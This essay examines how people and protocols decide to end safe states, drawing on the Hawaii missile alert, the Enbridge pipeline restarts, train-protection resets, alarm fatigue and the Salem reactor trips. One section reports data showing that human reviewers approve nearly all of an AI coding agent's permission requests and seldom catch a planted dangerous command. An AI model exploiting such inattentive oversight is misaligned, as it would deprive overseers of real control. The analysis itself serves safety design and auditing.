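The agency's checklist for a missile alert had 20 steps. According to Oliveira, the last three dealt with ending the alert. They covered the military's decision that the missile would miss, what to do if the expected impact time passed without news, and keeping the agency's leaders informed, but not informing the public. The drill on January 13 was meant to stop after step seven, so it would not have reached those steps. Records showed 26 successful practice runs of the checklist. Planning staff had already noticed that it needed an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that adding one would have prevented the delay.

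The same gap could have caused trouble in a real attack. According to KSL's *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*, a separate review by Brigadier General Kenneth Hara found no protocol for deciding on an all-clear if, for example, a missile was intercepted or landed harmlessly.

Within two weeks the agency had added an "all clear" option to the menu in its alert software. It also wrote a correction template and began requiring two officers to validate every alert and test, as NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* describes. Authorities outside Hawaii may have had the same problem. More than 1,000 state and local authorities could send such alerts, and DHS OIG found that FEMA recommended but did not require that their software be able to cancel one. FEMA agreed to change that.

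Staff can correct a false alarm quickly and still be slow and careful about declaring a real emergency over, because the two decisions depend on different evidence. Knowing how a false alarm arose can be enough to withdraw it, but ending a real emergency requires learning that the hazard has gone. In Hawaii the staff knew which colleague had sent the alert and that he had sent it during a drill. In the terms used earlier, *p*, the chance that the hazard was present, was practically zero, while *W*, the loss from holding on, was growing every minute. So many people called 911 that many calls did not connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, and some of the callers may have been trying to report heart attacks or car crashes.

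An agency could also use a fast route to withdraw a true warning by mistake. The guards in Los Angeles presumably thought their alarm was false too, but they were guessing, whereas the staff in Hawaii could trace the error to a particular click. An agency should use the fast route only if it can trace the error in the same way, ideally after calling whoever would detect the real hazard, which in Hawaii was the military's Pacific Command.

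### Ending a tsunami warning

Two bodies decide when a tsunami emergency is over. A regional center, such as the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu, issues the warning and cancels it once ocean buoys and tide gauges show that the threat has passed. After the cancellation, evacuees must still wait for local authorities to decide when they may return to the shore.

The center can track a wave across an ocean, but it cannot see whether a bridge has cracked, a gas main is leaking, or strong currents are still tearing boats loose in a harbor. The town's officials can check these things but may not know whether another wave is coming.

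For many years, the center told local authorities in its bulletins that they could assume the threat had passed after two hours without damaging waves. If no major wave had come, they were to count from the expected arrival time. The center added that the all-clear had to be decided locally because local conditions varied so much. A town can also apply a rule like this without hearing from the center, which is useful if an earthquake has cut the phone lines.

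The wait has to be long because tsunami waves can be an hour or more apart, and the first is often not the largest. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, the first waves to reach Crescent City, California, did limited damage. The sea looked calm between waves, as is normal in a tsunami, and some people went back to the waterfront to clean up or collect belongings. The largest wave came later, and some of those who had returned died.

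When the decision is divided, people may take a news report that the center has "canceled" the warning as an all-clear and go to the beach before local officials have checked it. The cancellation message should therefore tell people to stay away until those officials let them back. It also has to be clear in advance which local official decides, or each office may wait for another to act.

### How long to keep people out

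An evacuation should generally continue until someone with clear authority to end it has evidence that the hazard won't return once the emergency measures stop. If the alarm was a mistake, evidence of the mistake is enough to end the evacuation, and the correction should go out at once through the same channels as the alarm.

Waiting for that evidence can be hard on evacuees. In Garden Grove, about 34,000 people were under evacuation orders for roughly three and a half days and another 16,000 for four and a half. That comes to about 190,000 person-days if everyone left. ABC7 reported that on Sunday most shelters were full and families were sleeping in their cars. One evacuee told the city council that many of her neighbors had been too poor to leave.

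Long evacuations can also kill. Officials in Japan have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to indirect effects of the 2011 disaster, such as stress and interrupted medical care. Long displacement from the area around the damaged nuclear plant contributed to many of these deaths. Frail people are at particular risk when a hospital or nursing home has to move in a hurry.

Releasing people in stages reduces the total time they spend evacuated. The chance of a fire at the tank was the same for everyone, but a fire would have done far more harm to someone across the street than to someone two miles away. *H*, the loss from a wrong release, was therefore smaller at the edge of the zone, so officials could let people there return sooner. Letting them return on Monday instead of Tuesday saved about 34,000 person-days of evacuation.

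People also go home before officials end an evacuation. Officials in Garden Grove noticed residents returning on Sunday, when the tank was hotter than its gauge could measure. Those residents had been out for two days and had no return date. Officials could not honestly have given them one, but they could explain what had to happen first, as Covey did on Monday when he said that the temperature had to keep falling. People will probably wait longer if they know the condition for their return.

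## How reliable are the people at the gate?

At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge, its owner, controlled it from Edmonton, Canada, where an operator was in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The nearest pump station stopped automatically and several alarms appeared, including one from software that compares the amount of oil entering and leaving the line. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the staff attributed the alarms to column separation, a bubble of vapor in the pipe. This is normally harmless but looks much like a burst on a control-room screen.

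The leak alarm cleared within minutes. It does so after any shutdown, because the oil stops flowing, but the operators found it reassuring.

At 4:04 the next morning, a new shift restarted the line. The leak alarm returned eight minutes later, and the pressure downstream of the Marshall pumps stayed near zero. A company rule required operators to stop pumping if they couldn't resolve such a problem within ten minutes. They pumped for an hour, relying partly on an unapproved draft procedure. By then oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in total. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

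The shift crew stopped the line and phoned a supervisor. The analyst responsible for the leak alarms said they were false because column separation makes the software unreliable, and the supervisor approved another restart. This second restart, at 7:20, lasted half an hour and had the same result. The operator said "Something about this feels wrong" just before his shift ended.

Enbridge learned of the burst at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after it happened, when a gas company worker phoned to report oil running into a creek. About 683,000 of the 843,000 gallons spilled, or 81%, came out during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms, and the cleanup cost more than $767 million.

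At least six people discussed restarting. Nearly all of them relied on the same readings and the analyst's explanation of them, although the operators formally had the final say on stopping the flow. The operator at the receiving terminal suspected a leak and said so, but the analyst dismissed the idea.

Column separation usually forms where the elevation changes, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The break was also within walking distance of the pump station, 0.6 mile away. When a shift lead finally asked about sending someone, a regional manager thought it unnecessary, because people would have smelled a burst and nobody had phoned. Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none, and never called Enbridge. The lack of calls to the control room would have been good evidence against a leak only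 if leaks reliably led to calls.

The staff's first guess was still reasonable. The pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz estimated in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false, and this line had had three column separations in the past year. But an hour of pumping with no pressure should have changed their minds. If, to use invented numbers, this happens after 95% of bursts and 5% of column separations in flat country, it raises a 1% chance of a burst to 16%. That is far too high for a restart when the alternative is to wait for someone to walk 0.6 mile.

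### Drivers who reset and drove on

Britain's railways have counted how often drivers wrongly drive on after a safety system has correctly stopped their train. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal. Before moving again, the driver must call the signaller, who controls the signals and can see where other trains are. In a "reset and continue" event, the driver releases the brakes and drives on without calling.

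On August 18, 2006, a freight driver at Purley, south of London, passed a red signal because he mistook the next platform's green signal for his own. An automatic system stopped his train 35 meters past the red signal. According to *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), by Britain's rail accident investigators (RAIB), he probably thought this was a false stop, because the brakes had come on twice before at Purley for reasons he regarded as false and he could see green signals ahead, which were actually for a passenger train. He pulled out his control key, put it back in to reset the system, and set off through points (a track switch) set for the passenger train. That train's driver had already seen the danger and stopped. The freight train ran about a mile before it reached a signal that the signaller had turned to red.

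The driver had 36 years of experience. He had also slept very little the night before, and RAIB lists fatigue as a possible factor.

Between July 2001 and the 2007 report, drivers reset and continued 22 times. They did so after 8% of the 50 most recent TPWS stops at signals. By the end of 2014, they had done so after 41 of 929 stops at red signals, or 4.4%. These figures measure a human confirmation gate unusually directly, because in every case the train really had passed a red signal.

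Industry research summarized by RAIB found several causes. The system also braked trains near speed restrictions and at the ends of platforms, often when drivers saw no need. To report a stop, drivers had to call the signaller and write a report, and they reported only about a third of stops. The system held the brakes on for 60 seconds, but drivers had learned to shorten the wait by switching the cab controls off and on again.

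The railways responded partly by reducing the demands on drivers. A 2005 rule change reduced the disruption after a stop near a speed restriction or the end of a platform. Network Rail, which owns the track, applied to remove about 40% of the sensors at speed restrictions. Both changes should lead drivers to take the remaining stops more seriously and make calling the signaller less of a routine nuisance.

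Engineers also changed the cab display. According to Rail Engineer, the same light on the older panel flashed silently whether the train had passed a red signal, been speeding, or braked because the driver had not acknowledged a warning. The newer panel has a light for each cause and a spoken message, such as "SPAD alert, contact signaller" (SPAD means "signal passed at danger"). RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS* reports that drivers in simulator tests of a prototype identified the cause correctly 92% of the time, up from 65%. A simulator cannot show how many drivers would then contact the signaller.

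Many trains still have the old panel. ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) still lists "reset and continue" as a remaining risk, and the rail regulator says it will press more operators to consider the newer equipment.

### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals have the best counts of false alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false positives.

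A correct alarm can also be useless to a nurse if the patient needs nothing. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms nurses had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next alarm. That fits alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alarms after many needless ones. But nurses whose patients set off many alarms may have been slower because they were busier.

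In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students steer a cursor while an automated aid watched some gauges for faults. The aid mostly gave false alarms for some students and mostly missed faults for others. False alarms were more harmful overall. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded less well to its alarms and relied on it less when it was silent, while those whose aid missed faults mainly showed the second effect. This suggests that a designer who accepts more false trips to avoid missing a hazard may lose some of the benefit, because the people at the gate may respond less well to the trips.

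False alerts do not always make people respond worse to true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined collision alerts from real air traffic control. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centers with more false alerts did not respond worse to the true ones. One likely reason is that controllers already watch the aircraft on radar and can quickly judge whether an alert makes sense, whereas Enbridge's operators had no such view of the pipe.

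People also miss things more often when they are rare, even without alarms. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who inspects a machine after every trip and almost never finds anything is in much the same position. The earlier base-rate calculation showed that this can happen even with an accurate detector.

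### Trusting the automation's "clear"

Alarm fatigue makes people doubt a warning. They may also believe a false "clear" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with students on a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that flagged events on the gauges. When the aid did not flag an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct reading.

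Experts are less likely to be misled by wrong automated suggestions, but it still happens. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. In the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

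A "ready to reset" lamp is also an automated suggestion, though it shows only that the trigger has gone. These experiments indicate that an operator is likely to infer more than that from it, and may not use better evidence even when it is available.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents often have to approve many small actions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval before running a command or changing a file. These are approval gates rather than exits from a safe state, but they provide rare data on how people behave when they have to approve something hundreds of times.

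Claude Code users approve 97% of confirmation requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such rates to "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users approve them without checking. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which is stronger evidence. Plans are fewer and longer, and users presumably have opinions about them. But bad plans may also be more common than bad commands.

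In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which gave it an interest in showing that people perform badly. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during the session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

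### How much credit does a person get?

In a layer of protection analysis, engineers at process plants estimate how often something could start an accident and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a dangerous fault arises once in ten years and operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the accident happens once in a hundred years, so the engineers credit the operators with reducing the risk tenfold.

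One in ten is the typical figure, as in HSE's guidance, and AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, notes that it assumes a simple, well-documented action. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies credit alarms with no risk reduction and others with a hundredfold reduction. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* attributes such differences to the difficulty of predicting human error. IEC 61511 caps the credit at tenfold for any protection that runs through a plant's ordinary control system, as most alarms do.

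Even a tenfold reduction in risk can be an optimistic estimate. Logerot (2022) points out in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that the instrument, the alarm and the operator all have to work. If the instrument and the alarm each work 98% of the time, the operator has to respond correctly about 94% of the time for the whole chain to reach the 90% that a tenfold reduction requires.

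Deciding to end a safe state is a different task from responding to an alarm. The measured results for people deciding whether to let something proceed vary widely.

| People and task | Dangerous cases let through | Equivalent risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plant operators answering an alarm (typical assumption) | 10% | 10-fold |
| British train drivers stopped after a red signal, to 2014 | 4.4% | 23-fold |
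| Claude Code testers, early in a session | About 83% | 1.2-fold |
| Claude Code testers, after 50 or more requests | About 95% | 1.05-fold |

A driver rarely passes a red signal, has a clear rule for what to do next, and may face a collision or an investigation. The testers faced a long series of similar requests with little at stake. A gate that people use forty times a shift is probably more like the testers' task, so a designer who claims a tenfold reduction for it needs evidence.

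### When the credit disappears

The credit also depends on what the person looks at. *LOPA and Human Factors* requires each layer of protection to be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* applies this to hardware by giving an alarm credit only if it doesn't share the transmitter, wiring or input card involved in the original fault.

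Suppose a gas detector trips a pump, and the operator can reset the pump once the detector reads "clear". The latch already keeps the pump off while the detector shows gas, so the operator can reduce risk only when the detector reads "clear" while gas is still present. An operator who checks only that reading on a screen will reset the pump every time this happens, and so provides no risk reduction, however careful they are.

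Now suppose that operators who walk to the pump with a handheld detector miss the gas 10% of the time. If a share *s* of resets happens from the screen alone, the chance that a false "clear" gets through is

*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*).

| Resets from the screen alone | False "clears" that get through | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10-fold |
| One in ten | 19% | 5-fold |
| Half | 55% | 1.8-fold |
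| All | 100% | None |

Skipping one walk in ten nearly halves the credit. In the earlier example, the chance that the hazard remained after a trip and a "clear" reading was about 1%, and the release threshold was 0.1%. Only the conditions in the first row bring the risk down to about that threshold.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Requiring an independent check restores the credit directly. The support for this comes mostly from accidents and arithmetic like this, since few researchers have tested it in trials. Examples include the handheld survey that US clinics must now do after brachytherapy and the temperature margin introduced after Three Mile Island. At Marshall, requiring someone to walk the line before restarting after an unexplained leak alarm would probably have prevented most of the spill. But Enbridge's staff had grown used to breaking an existing ten-minute rule,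 and many of the students in the flight simulator didn't use the reliable gauges they had. It therefore helps if the reset won't work without the check, for example because the button is at the pump.

Adding a second person sometimes helps catch more errors. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass, Elder and colleagues gave nurses a simulated patient and planted two mistakes. Nurses working alone caught the wrong vial 54% of the time and the wrong dose 9% of the time. Pairs caught the wrong vial 100% of the time and the wrong dose 33% of the time.

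Results from ordinary hospital practice are less encouraging. *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports observations of nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 1% got an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. Required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, perhaps because they were paying more attention or had picked the cases that worried them.

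Adding a second person may not catch a machine's mistakes either. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated their simulator experiment with pairs. The pairs were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them follow wrong advice less often, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed.

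Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) estimates how likely a second person is to fail once the first has failed. If each person alone fails 10% of the time and the two are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, the second person's chance of failing after the first has failed rises to (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%, and both fail 5.5% of the time. The formula rests largely on expert judgment, but it is a useful warning against multiplying two people's error rates as if they were independent. To limit this dependence, a second checker should see the raw evidence before hearing the first person's conclusion.

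Asking for a stated reason may help if people expect to answer for it. In another of the simulator experiments, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy, and those participants made fewer errors. This is weaker support for a text box on a reset screen, because people can enter the same two words every time. Enbridge's staff repeated the same reason, "column separation", all night. A form that asked what they would expect to see if the line had burst might have made the problem harder to miss.

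Delays have a mixed record. The 60-second hold on British trains was meant to ensure the train stopped, but drivers found a way around it. Enbridge's pipeline sat idle for ten hours before the first restart, but nobody used the time to look at it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of slowing people down before they accepted an AI system's suggestion, such as making them wait for it or give their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but participants liked them less. The result doesn't show how much the wait alone contributed. A delay is probably worth having when it gives someone time to do a particular check, and otherwise it mostly encourages shortcuts.

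Cutting spurious trips has better practical support. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot on one hospital unit, which widened some alarm limits and replaced many self-resetting alarms with ones a nurse had to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the staff reported no harm from missed events. One unit is too small to rule out rare harm, and fewer alarms do not guarantee a better response to each. But unlike many other remedies, which ask tired people to do more, the change saved work, so staff had little reason to resist it.

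The case for giving release authority to people who aren't under production pressure rests mainly on accident reports and common sense. A programmer waiting for an agent to finish a task is a poor judge of whether to interrupt it again, and a supervisor who is responsible for output has a reason to prefer the harmless explanation. Marshall supports this case less strongly than it may appear to. According to the NTSB, Enbridge's operators could stop the flow without fear of punishment, and their decisions resulted mainly from a wrong diagnosis, poor teamwork and a habit of stretching the rules. An independent official who saw the same screen and relied on the same analyst could easily have approved the restart too.

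Separating the person who approves an action from the person who takes it is more useful when the approver also has different evidence. A British train driver has a timetable to keep, while the signaller can see which other trains are in the way, so it makes sense to require the signaller's permission to move after a stop at a red signal. The rule already required this at Purley, but the equipment let the driver move without it. Even on the newer panel that Rail Engineer describes, the driver can press a button to end the spoken instruction to call the signaller.

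## How is a release protocol audited?

On February 22, 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up when an electrical fault set off many alarms. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off its switch, put it back and turned it, and the reactor shut down.

At almost the same moment, the protection system sent an automatic trip signal because the water level in a steam generator was too low. The signal should have opened two circuit breakers, either of which would have stopped the reactor, but both stuck. The manual trip worked because it also uses a separate release mechanism in each breaker. Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed, and the plant restarted the reactor.

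At 12:21 a.m. on February 25, with the reactor at 12% power, the water fell too low again and both breakers stuck again. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to What Is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. They took about half an hour to realize that the protection system had failed.

A computer printout had recorded the first failure. Dircks (1983) explains in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the plant's staff recognized it only on February 26, when questions from the NRC led them to read the printout more closely. They had reviewed the trip before restarting, but without a formal procedure. The plant's written rules required them only to find the cause of a trip, according to SAIC's *Review of Licensee and Applicant Responses to NRC Generic Letter 83-28* (1985), a contractor's report for the NRC. The staff could therefore establish why the reactor needed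 to stop without asking whether the automatic system had stopped it.

One breaker at Salem's other reactor had failed during a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real trip in January 1983. Another warning had come in 1981, when an industry body criticized the plant's preventive maintenance. The company was adding the breakers to a new maintenance program, which it aimed to complete in February 1983.

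### What the NRC required before a restart

In July 1983 the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, to the owners of every operating power reactor. The letter required owners to make sure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown and the response of safety equipment were "fully understood prior to plant restart". They had 120 days to report under oath how far they already complied.

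The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists four conditions for a restart. The right-hand column shows them applied to the first Salem trip.

| Condition for restart | Would it have blocked the restart after February 22? |
|---|---|
| The review team knows the root cause and the sequence of events | Yes, if the team had read the printout correctly |
| Staff have corrected the cause of the trip | Perhaps not, since the low water and the stuck breakers were separate problems |
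| The major safety systems responded within their limits | Yes, because the breakers had not opened |
| The review has found no new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs unusually often | Probably, after two similar breaker failures in six months |

Two people have to agree to the restart. One is a manager at shift-supervisor level or above who has held a senior operator's license, and the other is an engineer trained to analyze such events. If either refuses, the reactor stays off until a review committee has reviewed the trip. The committee must also assess the event if any of the four conditions is not met. Staff have to preserve the physical evidence so the committee can reach its own conclusion.

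At Salem, the operations manager may approve a restart if the cause is clear and all the equipment worked. Otherwise, a committee investigates and the general manager decides. NRC staff doubted that operators could read the event printouts well enough, even after new training, so the company also agreed to have an instrument department supervisor read each printout before restart.

According to SAIC, the recorders should separate events about 100 milliseconds apart, sample quantities such as pressure at least every 10 seconds, and cover the period from five minutes before the trip to ten minutes after it. They also need a power supply that survives the trip, and the plant must keep the data for the rest of its life.

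The fine timing matters in a case like Salem's. Suppose the automatic signal arrives, the breakers stay shut, and a manual trip opens them two seconds later. A recorder that samples every 10 seconds might show only that the reactor was on and then off, which is also what a successful automatic trip looks like. (SAIC writes that Salem had not kept the February 22 printout. But Dircks describes staff rereading it, in a report from the following month, which is probably the better source.)

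Two years after the letter, SAIC listed 24 plants with acceptable event recorders and printouts. These plants had failed to meet, or failed to show that they met, the rules on which quantities to record, how to track them over time, and how long to keep the data. SAIC had grouped plants by result, so the list does not represent the whole industry.

Some restarts, after longer shutdowns for safety or management problems, also need the NRC's approval. Congress had its audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), review those decisions. GAO's 1989 report states its finding in the title, *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable--But Criteria Needed*. Without written criteria, an auditor can judge whether a restart seemed sensible but can't check whether it followed the rules.

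### Looking for other ways out

A plant can audit its release protocol even if it has never had an incident like the one at Salem. Auditors review the design, run a functional test, check the records, and assess how well the people at the gate perform.

In the design audit, the auditor checks whether anything can end the safe state without human action. The auditor starts at the last device in the chain, such as the valve or the contactor that feeds the motor, and works backward through everything that can energize it. This is slower than starting from the plant's list of safety equipment, but that list may be incomplete, as it was at Salem, where it omitted the reactor-trip breakers.

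| Possible way out | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Power returns after a cut | Does the controller still hold the trip when it starts up again? |
| Someone updates the software | Does the new program start with the latch on, and does it keep the manual-reset setting? |
| A command arrives over the network | Who can send a reset, or change the value in memory that stands for one? |
| Someone ends a bypass or a maintenance mode | Does the same action clear the latch? |
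| Someone resets a neighboring system | Does that reset release this machine too? |
| A timer runs out | Does the stop command expire? |
| A script runs on the operator's computer | Can it press the reset button on the screen? |

The designer then has to close each path or justify it in writing as an automatic exit, as with the electrolyzer's vent. The software update is easy to overlook because the people who install it may not think of it as a change to a safety device. An update can also invalidate the audit's findings, so the auditor should record which program version they cover.

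### Tripping the system on purpose

The functional test checks the equipment itself. With everyone clear of the machine and someone ready to cut the power, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Trip the machine by acting on the real sensor, for example by breaking the light beam.
2. Press the reset while the trigger is still present. Nothing should happen.
3. Remove the trigger and wait longer than the longest timer in the system. Nothing should move.
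4. Cut the power and restore it. Nothing should move.
5. Press the reset. The machine should accept it but stay still.
6. Press "start". The machine should run.
7. Trip it once more, to make sure that the protection is active again.

The NRC ordered a similar test of reactor resets in 1980, after the problem at North Anna.

The tester should also check each mechanism separately. At Salem, a test that used only the manual trip could have passed even with the automatic release mechanism stuck, because the other mechanism would have opened the breaker. After 1983, the NRC required plants to test the two mechanisms independently. Similarly, if a machine has one reset button on the fence and another on a screen, each should be tested, because testing one doesn't show whether the other works.

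### Checking the records

The record of each release should show who ended the safe state, when, and on what evidence. "Area checked, OK" is weak evidence because someone can type it without going to the area. A time-stamped reading from a handheld detector is much better because an auditor can compare it with the detector's memory.

Salem's new form is a good model. Staff attach the event printout and the recorder charts, and they note any alarms that should have appeared but didn't. This note is useful because people tend to forget missing alarms when they explain the ones they saw.

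The auditor should work through the records in both directions. Starting from a release record and looking for the raw data behind it can expose an invented check. Starting from the controller's list of trips and looking for the matching release records can expose a release that nobody wrote down. The controller, the door locks and the handheld detectors also need clocks that agree, or the auditor may mistake a proper check for one that came too late. (The EU's AI Act has logging rules of its own, which the next section covers.)

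### Measuring performance

Records can be complete even when the people behind them approve everything. Process plants can already monitor part of this problem by following ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm management, or IEC 62682, its international counterpart. Both call for continuous monitoring of alarms and periodic audits of alarm procedures.

The guide figures for alarms mostly concern workload. For one operator, an average of one alarm per ten minutes is acceptable, an average of two is about the most they can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. Plants also count alarms that repeatedly switch on and off, alarms that stay on for more than a day, and alarms suppressed without permission.

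These figures can show that operators have too many alarms to think about each one. They are much less useful for judging whether operators then made the right decision, so a confirmation gate needs its own metrics.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from trip to release | The median and the shortest time | Checks are getting shorter | Crews have become more efficient |
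| Share released within seconds | Releases faster than the check could take, divided by all releases | Nobody did the check | A colleague was already at the machine |
| Share later reversed | Releases that someone then undid, divided by all releases | The first decision was wrong | The second person was overcautious |
| Repeat trips | Releases followed by the same trip within an hour, divided by all releases | The cause is still there | The sensor is faulty |
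| Bypasses left in place | Bypasses still on after their time limit | A protection is missing | A repair has taken longer than planned |

As with Claude Code's commands, an auditor can learn little from a high approval rate if hazards are rare. Suppose a careful operator catches 90% of real hazards, and a hazard remains after 10% of trips. The operator should then refuse 9% of releases, and the chance of 60 approvals in a row is 0.91⁶⁰, or about 0.3%, so such a run would be a good reason to investigate. But if a hazard remains after only 1% of trips, the chance is 0.991⁶⁰, or 58%, and the same run would not be unusual.

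### A gate that exists only on paper

The following log is invented. A gas detector trips a pump, and the written protocol requires someone to walk to the pump with a handheld detector, take a reading, and return to the control room to press the reset. The round trip takes at least four minutes.

| Trip | Time until the fixed detector reads "clear" | Time from "clear" to reset | Operator | Entry in the log |
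|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:10 | 90 s | 5 s | A | Handheld 0% |
| Tue 14:32 | 60 s | 540 s | B | Handheld 0%, seal dry |
| Thu 03:05 | 120 s | 4 s | A | Handheld 0% |
| Thu 03:21 | 150 s | 6 s | A | Handheld 0% |
| Thu 03:40 | 200 s | 5 s | A | Handheld 0% |
| Sat 11:15 | 45 s | 8 s | C | Handheld 0% |
| Sun 22:50 | 80 s | 3 s | A | Handheld 0% |
| Mon 10:05 | 70 s | 5 h | B | Handheld 4%, seal leaking, repaired |

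An auditor who checks only that the form is complete would pass all eight entries, since each has a name, a time and a reading.

An operator could set out as soon as the pump trips, so the four-minute walk has to fit between trip and reset. In six of the eight cases, that interval was 205 seconds or less, which is too short. Unless somebody else was at the pump with a detector, those six readings are made up. The handheld detector's memory would show whether they were taken.

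Two of the eight releases led to another trip within an hour. On Thursday morning, the gas took longer to clear each time, going from 120 seconds to 150 and then 200. A growing leak could explain this, and Operator B found a leaking seal four days later.

In the previous section's formula, *s* is the share of resets that happen from the screen alone. Here it is 0.75, so if a proper check misses gas 10% of the time, the chance that a false "clear" gets through is

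0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.775.

The gate reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.3, although a safety study may have credited it with ten.

Operator A may not be to blame, because all five of A's trips came late in the evening or at night. If A was alone and couldn't leave the control room, A couldn't have followed the protocol on those shifts. Moving the reset to the pump or adding a second person would help more than a reprimand. If a rule barred operators from pressing the reset for four minutes, they would probably just wait four minutes and type "0%".

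### How many cases are enough?

Auditors can rarely check every release, so they have to decide how many to sample. A medical pilot program in Utah is a current example. It uses an approval gate, but the sampling arithmetic is the same.

In October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing first-time acne prescriptions to adults in Utah. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and severe acne is excluded from the program. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. They then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage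 as covering 500 patients, which would make 600 in all and change the result only slightly.)

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

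Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record in 100 cases still allows a true error rate of about 3%, and a clean record in 500 allows about 0.6%. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, the physicians would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

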